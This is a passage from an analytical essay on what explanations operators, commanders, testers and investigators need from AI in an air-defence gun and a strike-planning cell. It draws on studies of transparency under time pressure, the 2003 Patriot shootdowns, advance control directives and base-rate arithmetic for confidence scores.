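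A bad explanation can mislead anyone who is watching. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program marked the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky", and then the parts that counted as evidence for "transverse flute". The two marked pictures were very similar, but anyone who saw only the husky one would have found it convincing. A more detailed explanation might expose the problem, but it would require time and expertise that soldiers in combat don't have.

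He also worries that armies given good explanations may assume that anyone trained on a similar system can operate this one, or that reading the screen can replace long practice. Explainability would then become a formality before sending out a weapon with people who cannot predict what it will do.

Wood thinks operators instead need the kind of familiarity that a handler has with a dog. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including one that means there might be food and one that means Buddy knows there is. He could describe the second to a stranger as faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist may know far more about why dogs behave as they do and still predict Buddy's behavior less well than Wood can. He concludes that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and fix systems.

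The argument is strong when applied to the crew. It fits the conclusion of a US Army engineering psychologist, quoted by Puscas, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. But Wood also uses the Vincennes disaster to argue that explainability is irrelevant, and the example proves less than he suggests. An explanation of the ship's algorithms would probably not have saved the airliner, but a display that made it obvious which way the aircraft was moving might have. Wood's objections apply to explaining why a system reached its output, but not to showing status, objects and next actions.

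The argument is much weaker for the planning cell. The cell has a day, so the objection about the tempo of combat mostly doesn't apply. An analyst familiar with the software might know that it is generally poor with farm buildings, but not whether the seventh nomination is a barn or an ammunition store. Dog handlers learn from quick feedback, because they see whether the dog finds the food, but the cell may never find out who was in a building. An analyst who never learns which nominations were wrong could become very familiar with the software without getting better at predicting it.

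### Handlers from training to repair

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses the comparison to set out what handlers would do throughout a system's life. Future handlers are present while engineers train the system. They look at the data, observe the system's mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler decides whether it is safe to "take off the leash", can refuse to do so, and is responsible for the result. Afterwards, the handler helps diagnose and repair the system and has a say in any retraining.

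One of the airfield's gunners might spend several weeks at a test range while pilots fly in from awkward angles, and learn that the gun confuses helicopters with drones when they approach low and head-on. In an eight-second alert, that knowledge would probably help more than a paragraph on the screen.

Wood acknowledges that machines differ from dogs. A fault in one networked system can spread to many weapons at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, whereas AI fails because of programming errors, electronic attack or corrupted training data. A single mistake by an AI is also more likely to point to a wider defect. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines, and Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He suggests keeping the program separate from the vehicle, so that soldiers can sacrifice the vehicle without losing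 the AI they know.

These differences may weaken the model more than Wood allows. A handler can see that a dog is frightened, but a crew may see no sign of corrupted data until it matters. A software update can also change the system overnight, so the crew may in effect be working with a different dog. Wood set aside systems that keep learning in the field in his original argument. Puscas thinks it is especially hard to train people on these systems, because the systems may learn one thing in training and another in operation.

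The newer paper is slightly more favorable to explanations. In a note, Wood accepts that they could improve the predictions of a handler who already knows the system well, but says they could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts. He thinks only experiments comparing real teams with and without explanations can show which happens.

### When the handler's experience no longer applies

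The hardest case for the handler model is when the gun moves from summer trials to a snowy airfield, as in the earlier example, and an allied unit there has helicopters the handler has never seen. It is the hardest because the handler learned everything they know about the gun somewhere else.

Wood argues that people who know a system well also know that they cannot be sure how it will behave in a new environment. A good handler would therefore advise keeping the gun switched off there. But the handler has to notice that the environment is new. Snow is obvious, but everyone could miss a different coating on the helicopters that changes how they appear on an infrared camera.

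In a summary of its work on data problems, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021) warns that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in real use as they did in tests, and that some of their failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". If that is right, no amount of time with the gun will let a handler foresee those failures. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* similarly concludes that teaming people with machines is not enough on its own to prevent unintended harm. Wood could reply that dogs sometimes bite the wrong person too, and that his model at least makes clear who is responsible. That clarity is useful, but it would not protect the helicopter.

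*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), UNIDIR's main study of the subject, sets out two demands: AI should do what people expect, and "it must do so for intelligible reasons". A system can meet the first demand and fail the second. If the gun's classifier relied on the background in the summer trials, its handler could still have predicted its behaviour perfectly in those trials, but only a faithful explanation would have warned that it might fail in snow.

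The best argument for understanding why a system works is that the reason can still apply in conditions where nobody has a track record with it. The campaign group Article 36 argues that without sufficient understanding, people also lose predictability. Wood is right that familiarity can serve the same purpose in familiar conditions, but it seems unlikely to do so in unfamiliar ones, such as snow.

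The crew still could not use such an explanation in eight seconds. The people who need it are the tester who decides whether the summer results still count and the commander who decides whether to switch the gun on. Holland Michel likewise asks what level of understanding is appropriate for a given use, and UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the announcement that accompanied his study, extends the question to every stage of a system's life. A sensible requirement would be to train the crew to predict what the gun will do, warn them when conditions leave the tested range, and give the explanation to those who set that range.

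### Asking people what they need

Any list of who needs which explanation is partly guesswork if it is drawn up without studying the people who use the system. Puscas describes studies in which operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about pointing it at the right place and had little interest in controlling the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. An engineer who explained the flight controls to them would have explained the wrong thing.

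Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) design robots for places such as nuclear waste stores, where both workers and regulators have to trust the machine. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, they recommend consulting representative samples of everyone who will depend on the explanations, and taking into account where the system will operate. This requires identifying the groups first. Leue and colleagues separate stakeholders, who have an interest in the system, from addressees, who receive an explanation. For example, people living near the airfield are stakeholders but not addressees of the crew's display.

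The next step is to put people in a situation and ask what they want to know. Luckcuck and colleagues cite earlier work that did this with 16 people from the nuclear sector. For the gun, a researcher could freeze a simulator two seconds after an alert and write down the crew's first question. The planning cell could work through an old nomination while someone notes where the analyst gets stuck.

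People sometimes answer direct questions with what sounds respectable instead of what is true. Few officers would tell an interviewer that they don't want to see more about civilian risk. Short stories about other people in a difficult position can help avoid this problem, and may also bring out worries about blame. Puscas warns that a fully explained system could shift the entire responsibility for an error onto the operator. To protect themselves, some operators may therefore ask for less information, and others for all of it.

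The answers then need sorting by type. Luckcuck and colleagues concentrate on "why did you do this?" and "why can't you do that?". In their example, a rover skips a waypoint and reports that it detected an obstacle. When an inspector asks why it cannot go to another waypoint, the rover runs the instruction internally, without moving, and reports that the waypoint is too close to a drum of waste. A weapons tester could use the same method to ask why the gun cannot fire towards the control tower, while the investigator mostly needs answers about past actions.

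Their design explains decisions made from explicit plans and stored beliefs, and it confines learned models to narrower jobs such as recognising images. A system built this way could report that the gun fired because it had classified the object as a drone, but it couldn't explain why the classifier did so, which is the important part for the helicopter pilot.

Once there is a draft, the nine requirements in Leue and colleagues make a useful checklist. They include presentation, content, timing, scope, correctness and whether the explanation measurably helps. The list came from published literature and two invented traffic scenarios, so it cannot replace interviews. In one scenario, which is still a good model for the crew, an ambulance driver approaching a junction he cannot see properly receives a recommended route and live pictures to check it against.

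Their final definition also requires provably correct information. That is realistic for a coffee machine with a complete technical model, but not for a learned classifier used on a battlefield, and they concede that models of a system's surroundings cannot be completely correct. A contract should require measured faithfulness instead. Those drafting it should also treat stated preferences with caution. Luckcuck and colleagues mention two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that referred to the system's goal. The researchers who ran the larger study thought these explanations may have done well because they were longer and more detailed.

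### The two cases filled in

The entries below are a first draft of the kind that interviews with the crew and the cell should then correct.

| Person | Air-defence gun | Planning cell's software |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Image features behind each confusion of drone and helicopter; during training and after every wrong engagement | Sources and weightings behind each wrong nomination; during development and after every confirmed error |
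| Tester | Error rates by weather, angle and aircraft type, with the likely cause of each cluster; before delivery and after each update | Error rates by building type and source, with the likely cause of each cluster; before delivery and after each update |
| Legal reviewer | Conditions in which people can foresee and limit the gun's effects; months before first use | What the software can and cannot establish about a building; months before first use |
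| Commander | Tonight's weather and air traffic compared with the tested range; before activation | Claimed military use of each building, remaining doubts, and which of them another drone flight could settle; before the evening decision |
| Operator | Mode, object, one or two checkable facts, countdown and any out-of-range warning; within eight seconds. Limits and the effect of the stop button; in training | For the analyst: status of each source, building outline, dated evidence with any conflicts, known weak spots, expiry time and the effect of rejection; during the day |
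| Investigator | Sensor data, classifications, screen contents and button presses on one clock; logged at the time, read afterwards | Software version, sources available, and who accepted or rejected each nomination and why; logged at the time, read afterwards |

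## Fitting the explanation to the time available

Anyone writing a requirement for an operator's explanation should first work out how much time the operator has, then decide what the screen should show. The planning cell can use all six kinds of content described for the operator's display, but the gun's crew may not have time to read them.

### A time budget for the gun

The figures in this budget are invented. The airfield's radar detects an object 20 km away, closing at 300 metres per second, which is somewhat faster than an airliner cruises. It will arrive in about 67 seconds. The system spends 25 of those seconds tracking and classifying the object, and the interceptor, here a guided shell, needs another 15 to reach it. That leaves about 27 seconds for the crew. If three such objects arrive together and the crew considers them one after another, each gets 9 seconds:

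(20,000 m ÷ 300 m/s − 25 s − 15 s) ÷ 3 ≈ 9 s

At four words a second, a person can read at most 36 words in 9 seconds, which leaves no time to think. The three sample messages given earlier for the levels of situation awareness total 39 words, too many to read in that time.

Small changes to the situation alter the result a great deal.

| Change | Seconds for the crew | Seconds per object | Most words per object |
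|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Shell must hit 1 km before the runway | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| One object instead of three | 27 | 27 | 107 |
| Objects fly at 50 m/s, like a slow drone | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Radar first detects the objects at 12 km | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the gun hits the objects a kilometre short of the runway, the crew has its usual eight seconds. The most worrying case is late detection, which could easily happen if the objects fly low behind a hill. The gun would then have to fire as soon as the system had classified the object, so the crew would have no time to use an explanation. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the gun may fire in that situation.

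The crew also has to look at the map, remember what the pilots said on the radio and reach for the button. If that takes half of the eight seconds, there is time for about 16 words: "Object 14. Rated hostile. No friendly signal. Helicopter reported two kilometres north. Firing in eight seconds." The message includes a fact that points against the classification, and the gunner can check it at a glance. It omits how the classifier weighed size against speed because the gunner couldn't use that information.

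A designer could give the crew more time to check the system's classifications by alerting them sooner. If the system classified objects after 15 seconds of tracking instead of 25, each of the three would get about 12 seconds. But the classifications would then rest on less data and be more likely to be wrong.

### What haste does to a good display

A better display might partly make up for a lack of time. Tatasciore and Loft tested this idea in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a software aid's advice. They had either 12 or 25 seconds to decide, and the aid showed either little or much of its reasoning.

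Participants with 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload than those with 25 seconds. The more transparent display improved accuracy, and people trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. But the display did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that haste can affect how people process even very transparent information.

The group's later versions of the task suggest why. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants compare two vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them. These three factors are weighted differently in each mission, and rain or other conditions may change the scores. The aid sometimes overlooks a condition or miscalculates its effect. On the fuller display, an overlooked condition appears on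 the map but has no symbol on a bar graph, so participants can find the error only if they have time to compare the two.

Transparency also helps people accept correct advice more than it helps them reject incorrect advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found this in the time-pressure experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the group's experiments and found that transparency increased correct acceptances and sped up correct decisions, but did not reliably increase correct rejections. In the first of the 2025 paper's two new experiments, the fuller display raised correct acceptance from 88% to 92%, while correct rejection was, if anything, slightly lower.

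This is a serious limitation for the gun because the helicopter's safety depends on correct rejection. The crew also has less time than the hurried participants did, and the gun fires if nobody acts, whereas the participants had to choose. Participants in the later experiments were students at a desk who stood to lose part of a small bonus, so we cannot assume the effects would be the same size at an airfield. A trained crew might do better because it knows its display, or worse because it is tired and frightened.

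Other experiments show that time pressure reduces accuracy even when the task is only to find something. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that participants gave the right answer 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high, mostly because they missed more items. They were no more accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%). By contrast, Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports that a highly reliable aid offset the effect of time pressure in a simulated medical search. However, people checked the aid less when they were hurried, and person and aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone.

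That last result holds only when the aid is reliable in the conditions at hand, and the crew is there largely for occasions when it isn't. The result is therefore a poor reason to remove the stop button, though a commander might be tempted to if a hurried supervisor mostly adds errors.

Showing a crew where to look, for example with a bright marker on an object, may help them more than giving them reasons. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants watched ships move and tried to identify the hostile one and what it was doing. Information about the automation's reasoning did not make them more accurate. When they picked the correct ship, they also identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, so they may not have needed help identifying the behaviour. Or remembering the ships' past moves may have left them too little mental capacity to read the explanation.

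People also differ in how much they can take in from a display. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved decisions only among participants who were better at controlling their attention. If a supplier demonstrates the gun in the morning with its most alert operators, the night crew may therefore be unable to match the results.

### Doctors under time pressure

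Doctors also act on uncertain evidence under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates to consult. In each round, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

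The AI improved the experts' performance overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. But in about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but when it did happen, the final estimates were further from the truth. Experts in a hurry generally relied more on the AI, while those with more experience relied on it less.

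This finding applies only partly to the crew. A percentage can be slightly or badly wrong, but the gun either fires at the helicopter or doesn't, so the crew's decision has no obvious equivalent of errors that grow larger without becoming more frequent. The finding applies more closely to the planning cell's estimates, such as the number of civilians in a building. If the software suggests 5 people and the analyst has ten minutes left, the analyst may settle on a number too close to 5. The study provides little evidence about explanations in either case, because its AI gave estimates without arguing for them.

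Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, more directly examine what to display. They gave 35 medical providers from six health systems limited time to decide whether the injured child in each of 12 simulated trauma cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers worked with no AI support, with a summary of the important patient information, or with the summary and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI to control when it was wrong.

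Providers were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no AI. The summary alone produced no significant improvement, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the summary with the recommendation, so the experiment doesn't prove that the recommendation made the difference. Neither kind of support slowed providers down. Some liked having a recommendation to check themselves against, while others thought it lacked nuance and might bias them.

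The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view, whereas the gun's crew starts with the machine's verdict. Mastrianni and colleagues also review experiments with non-experts that show why this order matters. When Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from it when it was wrong. When Cao and colleagues showed recommendations only after people had made an initial decision, more time made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer. In both studies, people with less time tended to stay with whatever came first.

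The crew sees the label "hostile" first. The system could show the object on the map for two seconds before the label appears, but that would use a quarter of the eight seconds the gunner has to stop a shot. Doctors also form their first view from patient information that arrives bit by bit, and the gunner has little comparable information. The emergency study is therefore encouraging about trained people under pressure, but it probably applies better to an analyst with ninety seconds to assess a moving vehicle than to a gunner with eight seconds.

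### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Patriot shootdowns show what happens when a crew gets a classification without the information needed to question it. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The British board of inquiry's findings, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, describe the battery's situation in some detail.

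The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of how the aircraft was flying. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal, got no answer, and believed it was under attack. It had about a minute to decide. Puscas's figure of ten seconds for a veto presumably covers a narrower part of the process, but even a minute left little time to investigate.

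The board thought the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered many missiles from around the world when they could have been matched to the threat from Iraq. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Its training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and paid too little attention to false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited its view of the surrounding air traffic. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held fire.

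On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The task force described the operating procedure as largely automatic and, like the British board, noted that operators had been trained to trust the software.

The table applies the British findings to the question of explanation. The needs and their timing are an interpretation of those findings.

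| What the crew had | What the crew needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| The label "anti-radiation missile" | Knowledge that the criteria were broad enough to include a returning jet | In training |
| No friendly identification signal | Knowledge that a friendly aircraft with a faulty transmitter looks the same | In training, with a reminder on the screen |
| A limited view of air traffic | The routes of returning aircraft, and a warning that its own picture was incomplete | Before the shift |
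| About a minute | The latest moment at which it could still fire in self-defence | During the alert |

During the alert, the screen should have shown only the last entry and short reminders of the others. The crew needed the rest of the information hours or months earlier. A countdown to the last safe moment to fire could have helped the crew, because waiting might have let the system correct itself. A countdown to the recommended shot would have encouraged them not to wait.

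Waiting would still have been risky, because if the object had been a missile, every second would have brought it closer to the people deciding whether to fire. A requirement can ensure that a crew knows the latest time it can safely fire, but a frightened crew may still fire earlier.

### Explaining before activation

If most of an explanation won't fit into an alert, operators can get it before anyone switches the weapon on. There is some evidence that this works. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people use an imperfect decision aid to avoid collisions at sea in a simplified task. In the first experiment, some participants learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid used. These participants followed the aid more and performed better.

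When the aid is mostly right, following it more often is useful. But a briefing would be dangerous if it made the crew trust the gun more without teaching them when to distrust it. A briefing therefore has to cover failures, such as how the gun confuses drones with helicopters that approach low and head-on.

Rehearsal can make this knowledge quick to use. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests slowing fast systems down in simulation so that people can work through each decision, including the probabilities involved. At a tenth of normal speed, the crew's eight seconds become 80, which is long enough to question the classification, consider what else the object could be and find out what the gun would have done in either case. The crew could then practise the same alert at full speed, and by the twentieth time a gunner may recognise the pattern without reading anything.

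The rehearsal has to include cases in which the gun is wrong, and probably more of them than the crew will meet in service, because a realistic error rate might produce only one mistake in a month of practice. But the extra errors may make the crew too suspicious, so that they stop the gun when a real drone approaches. Trainers can tell the crew the true error rate and finish with a run of realistic sessions, though it isn't clear how well this reduces the suspicion.

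Limits on use go a step further by removing some decisions from the alert altogether. For the gun, the commander might order that:

- between 22:00 and 04:00 it may fire only into the north-eastern sector, where no helicopter route runs
- it must hold fire within 2 km of any helicopter that has reported its position
- it must return to manual control if the friendly identification receiver fails, or if snow covers the ground

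Each rule needs a reason attached. A relief commander who doesn't know that the sector is free because of the helicopter schedule may leave the rule in place when the schedule changes.

Devitt would combine such decisions in an "advance control directive". She takes the idea from medicine, where people can write an advance care directive that says how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. In the military version, people with authority would choose the weapon's permitted actions in advance, with expert advice and without time pressure. They would first have to work with the system in development, training, exercises and trials to learn how it behaves. The directive would work like a contract that investigators could compare with what happened.

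The proposal schedules explanations for when there is time for them. It also makes clear who decided that the gun could fire into the north-eastern sector at 02:00. But it could fail at the airfield in several ways.

A rule cannot be written for a situation that nobody imagined, such as a damaged helicopter returning by the shortest route through a sector that the commander thought was empty. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may also not fully explain an AI's actions if its behaviour is emergent, meaning that it arises from the system's operation without anyone having specified it. She leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet the legal and ethical concerns.

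The system also has to determine whether a rule applies. A gun can follow the instruction "Do not fire at helicopters" only if its classifier identifies helicopters correctly. Rules that depend on a clock, a map or a receiver's status are much more dependable because they don't rely on the classifier. This is a good reason to write limits in terms of time and place wherever possible.

Information goes out of date too. A directive signed at 18:00 reflects the air traffic expected at that time. The longer the gun operates under it, the less the commander's careful reasoning applies to what is in the sky. A directive should therefore expire after a set period, or sooner if someone reports a relevant change.

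The medical comparison has its own weakness, because a commander's directive, unlike a patient's, is about other people, who haven't consented to it. The legal duty to cancel an attack also continues after activation, so an advance directive cannot replace the stop button. The crew still needs a short warning when conditions go outside the commander's limits. "Outside approved sector" fits into eight seconds much more easily than an explanation of why the sector was approved.

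### What the planning cell needs to read

The planning cell, by contrast, has 50 minutes per building if it works on twelve buildings from 08:00 to 18:00, provided the software doesn't nominate so many targets that each review is rushed. A person can read about 12,000 words in 50 minutes, so the limit is how long it takes to check the information. Another unit might need three hours to answer a question about an intercepted call, and a drone requested at 16:00 may return too late. The explanation should therefore be available first thing in the morning and list the slowest checks first.

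The explanation should cover the sources and their age, the assumptions, the rejected alternatives, and what would change the recommendation. The entries below are invented and concern the seventh nomination, which the software has labelled an ammunition store.

| Content | Entry for building seven | What the cell can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and their age | Drone video, 14 hours old; intercepted call, 9 days old; informant's report, filed yesterday about a visit 5 weeks ago | Ask for new video; find out whether the informant has been back |
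| Assumptions | The phone still belongs to the same man; covered trucks in the yard carry ammunition | Ask the intercept unit who has used the phone since |
| Rejected alternatives | Grain store, 31%; striking the road bridge instead, rejected because of traffic | Look for signs of a harvest; consider the bridge at night |
| What would change the recommendation | Without the call, the score falls from 64% to 38%; farm workers in the yard would end the nomination | Concentrate on the call; send a drone at the hour when workers would arrive |

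The age shown for a source should be the age of the observation. The informant's report arrived yesterday but describes an observation from five weeks ago, so a display of arrival times would make the oldest item on the list look like the newest. Whether five weeks matters depends on the claim, since the contents may have changed but the thickness of the walls won't have.

Assumptions are the hardest of the four to get out of learned software. The model may behave as if "covered trucks carry ammunition" without containing any statement to that effect. Engineers can list some assumptions that apply to every nomination, for example that the training videos came from the dry season. They can also record the fixed rules that link one program to another, such as how long the software treats a phone number as belonging to the same person. An analyst will have to infer others. The display should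 show which assumptions came from the software and which a person added, because readers may otherwise think the system accounted for something it never represented.

Rejected alternatives include other interpretations of the building and other actions the commander could take. If "ammunition store" scores 64% and most of the rest is "grain store", the cell has a specific civilian possibility to investigate. The alternative actions matter legally because Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. A commander who sees only one recommendation may not realise there was a choice.

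A planning cell can find out what would change the recommendation by rerunning the software without a particular source. A gun crew would not have time for this, but a planning cell would. The analyst can then see where an hour of checking is likely to matter. If the score barely moves when the drone video is removed, there is little point in spending that hour on sharper pictures of the same yard. The score could still be wrong for a reason that affects every source, so the rerun shows what the software depended on but does not prove that the building is labeled correctly.

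Each of the four subjects should have its own entry, with links to the original material. A smooth software-written summary may persuade readers more than the evidence justifies, and the analyst has no human author to ask about details such as who held the phone.

The same emergency-medicine research offers some support for this approach. Mastrianni and colleagues first surveyed 19 physicians, most of whom wanted to see the recommended treatment, the probability that it was needed and the patient information the model had used. However, these physicians had little time to decide and could not wait until the next day.

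### When longer deliberation does not help

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) expected people with more time, and more at stake, to be better at catching a machine's mistakes. His participants, recruited online, diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures built from blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with an AI's recommendations, 12 of which were wrong.

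The low-stakes group could earn a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The high-stakes group could earn £4.50, but had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive. Everyone received the larger bonus in the end. After exclusions, Johnson analysed data from 52 participants, 24 of them in the low-stakes group.

The raised-stakes group took longer over each decision when the AI's advice was available, a moderate effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.44, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium). But it was no more accurate overall, and it followed incorrect advice more often (*r* = 0.27, a small to medium effect). Its members said they trusted the AI about as much as the other group did.

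Johnson looked at cases in which participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their correct answer, with each additional standard deviation of time associated with roughly triple the odds (an odds ratio of 3.09). This advantage disappeared in the raised-stakes group. Johnson writes that longer deliberation was increasingly associated with deferring to wrong advice, but his published odds ratios suggest a milder reading. The low-stakes figure multiplied by the adjustment for raised stakes (3.09 × 0.32) is almost exactly 1, which means that extra time stopped helping but did not clearly do harm.

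The study has other limitations. Participants chose how long to take and may have taken longest over the images that confused them most, so the results do not show what would happen if a commander gave everyone another hour. They were not experts, and they received recommendations without explanations. They could also only keep looking at the same picture, while an analyst with more time might be able to send a drone.

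Higher stakes do not always have this effect. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, also varied the financial consequences of a wrong decision, in a task with uncrewed vehicles. Participants rejected incorrect advice more often when the risk was high. They could verify the advice with a calculator, at a financial cost, and did so more often for high-risk decisions. Having a tool that could settle the question may explain why their results differed from Johnson's. A more transparent aid did not make decisions more accurate, but it did make participants verify less, perhaps because they treated the explanation as a check.

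Telling people to be careful does not seem to be enough. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* reports an experiment in which participants whose trust did not match the aid's performance were told to take their time and examine the display closely. Their accuracy did not improve. Designers also cannot assume that people will open an explanation because it is available. When Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose the fuller display in the 2025 experiments, they chose it on only 41% of missions. In the experiment that varied the risk, they chose it on 37% of low-risk missions and 40% of high-risk ones, a difference that was not significant. Those decisions lasted no more than half a minute, so an analyst with a day may behave differently. Still, it would be unwise to show the age of the sources only to users who press a button.

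The cell's procedure should therefore specify how people use the time available. The analyst could write down what the building appears to be before seeing the software's label, then compare the two. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that methods like this can make people less willing to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations, and that users tend to find such methods less useful. For a planned strike, the cell may accept some extra incorrect rejections if it can look again the next day. The gun's crew couldn't make the same choice during an alert, which is one argument for tiered standards.

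The procedure could also require one check outside the software for every nomination, chosen from the entry on what would change the recommendation. For building seven, the cell would call the intercept unit about the phone. If the unit doesn't know who has used it since, the cell has learned something it would not have learned from another hour at the same screen, and the commander can decide whether 38% is enough to act on.

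## Adjusting the explanation when information is poor, conflicting or false

An explanation draws on the same sensors and reports as the output it explains, so bad information can degrade both, and giving the operator more time to read won't fix that. The explanation the operator needs depends on what is wrong with the information. The examples below are invented.

| Condition | At the airfield | In the planning cell |
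|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Fog blurs the camera image | Haze hides details in the drone video |
| Missing or old data | The friendly identification receiver is off | The only photograph of a building is six weeks old |
| Sources that disagree | The camera image looks like a drone, but the radar echo is large enough for a helicopter | An informant reports grain, while an intercepted call suggests ammunition |
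| Deliberate deception | An enemy drone copies a helicopter's usual approach | The enemy parks empty army trucks beside a barn to draw a strike |
| Lost link | The cable between the gun and the control room breaks | The cell loses contact with an armed drone it has sent |

Several of these conditions can happen together. Jamming, for example, may both add noise to the radar picture and cut a radio link.

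### Noisy sensors

Noise is random disturbance that hides part of what a sensor would otherwise detect. A classifier usually has to choose among the labels it knows, so in fog it still chooses one but makes more mistakes. Its explanation may not change, so the screen can still show "size and flight path match an attack drone" when the camera can barely detect the object's size. The crew needs to know that visibility is poor and how often the gun's alarms are right in those conditions.

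Suppose the sensors pick up 1,000 objects, of which 200 are military and 800 civilian. In clear weather the classifier flags 90% of the military objects and 5% of the civilian ones. In fog these rates change to 70% and 20%.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects flagged | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Civilian objects flagged | 40 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Total alarms | 220 | 300 |
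| Share of alarms that are right | 180 ÷ 220 ≈ 82% | 140 ÷ 300 ≈ 47% |

Most of the problem comes from false alarms on civilian objects, because there are four times as many civilian objects as enemies. Each percentage point added to the false alarm rate produces eight more false alarms, while each point lost from the detection rate removes only two correct ones. The crew also has to handle 80 more alarms, although there are no more enemies than before.

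If the display shows 82% with every alarm because 82% of alarms were correct in clear-weather trials, a crew that trusts this figure in fog will expect 18 wrong alarms in every 100 and get 53. Many systems calculate a separate score for each object, and these scores may drop as the image gets worse, but they are not guaranteed to drop far enough. Objects that the classifier does not flag are also more likely to be military in fog (60 of 700, or about 9%) than in clear weather (20 of 780, or about 3%).

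The same thing can happen in clear weather. If 5% of the objects are military, only 49% of the classifier's alarms are correct, even though every sensor check passes. A supplier who tested the classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian objects would have measured 95%. A contract that asks for an accuracy figure should therefore specify the mix of objects as well as the weather. The display should then use the figure for conditions like the current ones. If testers never covered such conditions, it should show "untested visibility" instead of a percentage.

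### What to do with "87%"

Puscas asks whether a score of 87% is enough to engage a target, which arithmetic can partly answer. If the score is accurate, the system is right about 6.7 times for every time it is wrong (87 ÷ 13), so attacking does less expected harm than holding fire only if a wrongful attack is less than about 6.7 times as bad as a wrongful failure to attack. A commander who considers shooting down a friendly helicopter 20 times as bad as letting a drone through would need a score above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%.

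Nobody can work out the threshold during an alert, so the commander has to set it before activation. The threshold also can't replace the law, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies at 95% confidence. The planning cell can also check the target again, and a confidence of 87% mainly helps it judge how useful another check might be.

This assumes that the 87% score is right for the place where the operator sees it. Suppose the supplier calibrated the score where 20% of objects were military, so the odds that an object was military were 1 to 4 before the sensors observed it. A score of 87% means odds of 6.7 to 1, so the sensor evidence multiplied the original odds by about 26.8. At an airfield where only 5% of objects are military, the starting odds are 1 to 19. The same evidence raises them to about 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 58%.

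Testers can do this calculation beforehand, since operators can't do it at the screen. A count, such as "In fog like this, 47 of 100 alarms were right," might also be easier to use than a percentage, because the crew can see which past cases the number refers to. The count doesn't show what the other 53 were, so the display should also name the most likely dangerous alternative, such as a helicopter.

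### Experiments with displayed confidence

Puscas cites research in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from the system. Other experiments have had less encouraging results.

In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students the group's usual task of choosing between two uncrewed vehicles, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 200 missions, half with the fuller display of the software's reasoning. For 67 students, the software also labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students learned in training that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right.

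The fuller display again helped the students accept correct advice but not reject incorrect advice. The confidence labels had no overall benefit on any measure, although the students did pay attention to them. When the software's advice was labelled only "somewhat" confident, the students took longer, reported a higher workload and rejected more advice, both correct and incorrect. They did not get significantly better at telling the two apart, and the fuller display did not help them make better use of a low-confidence warning.

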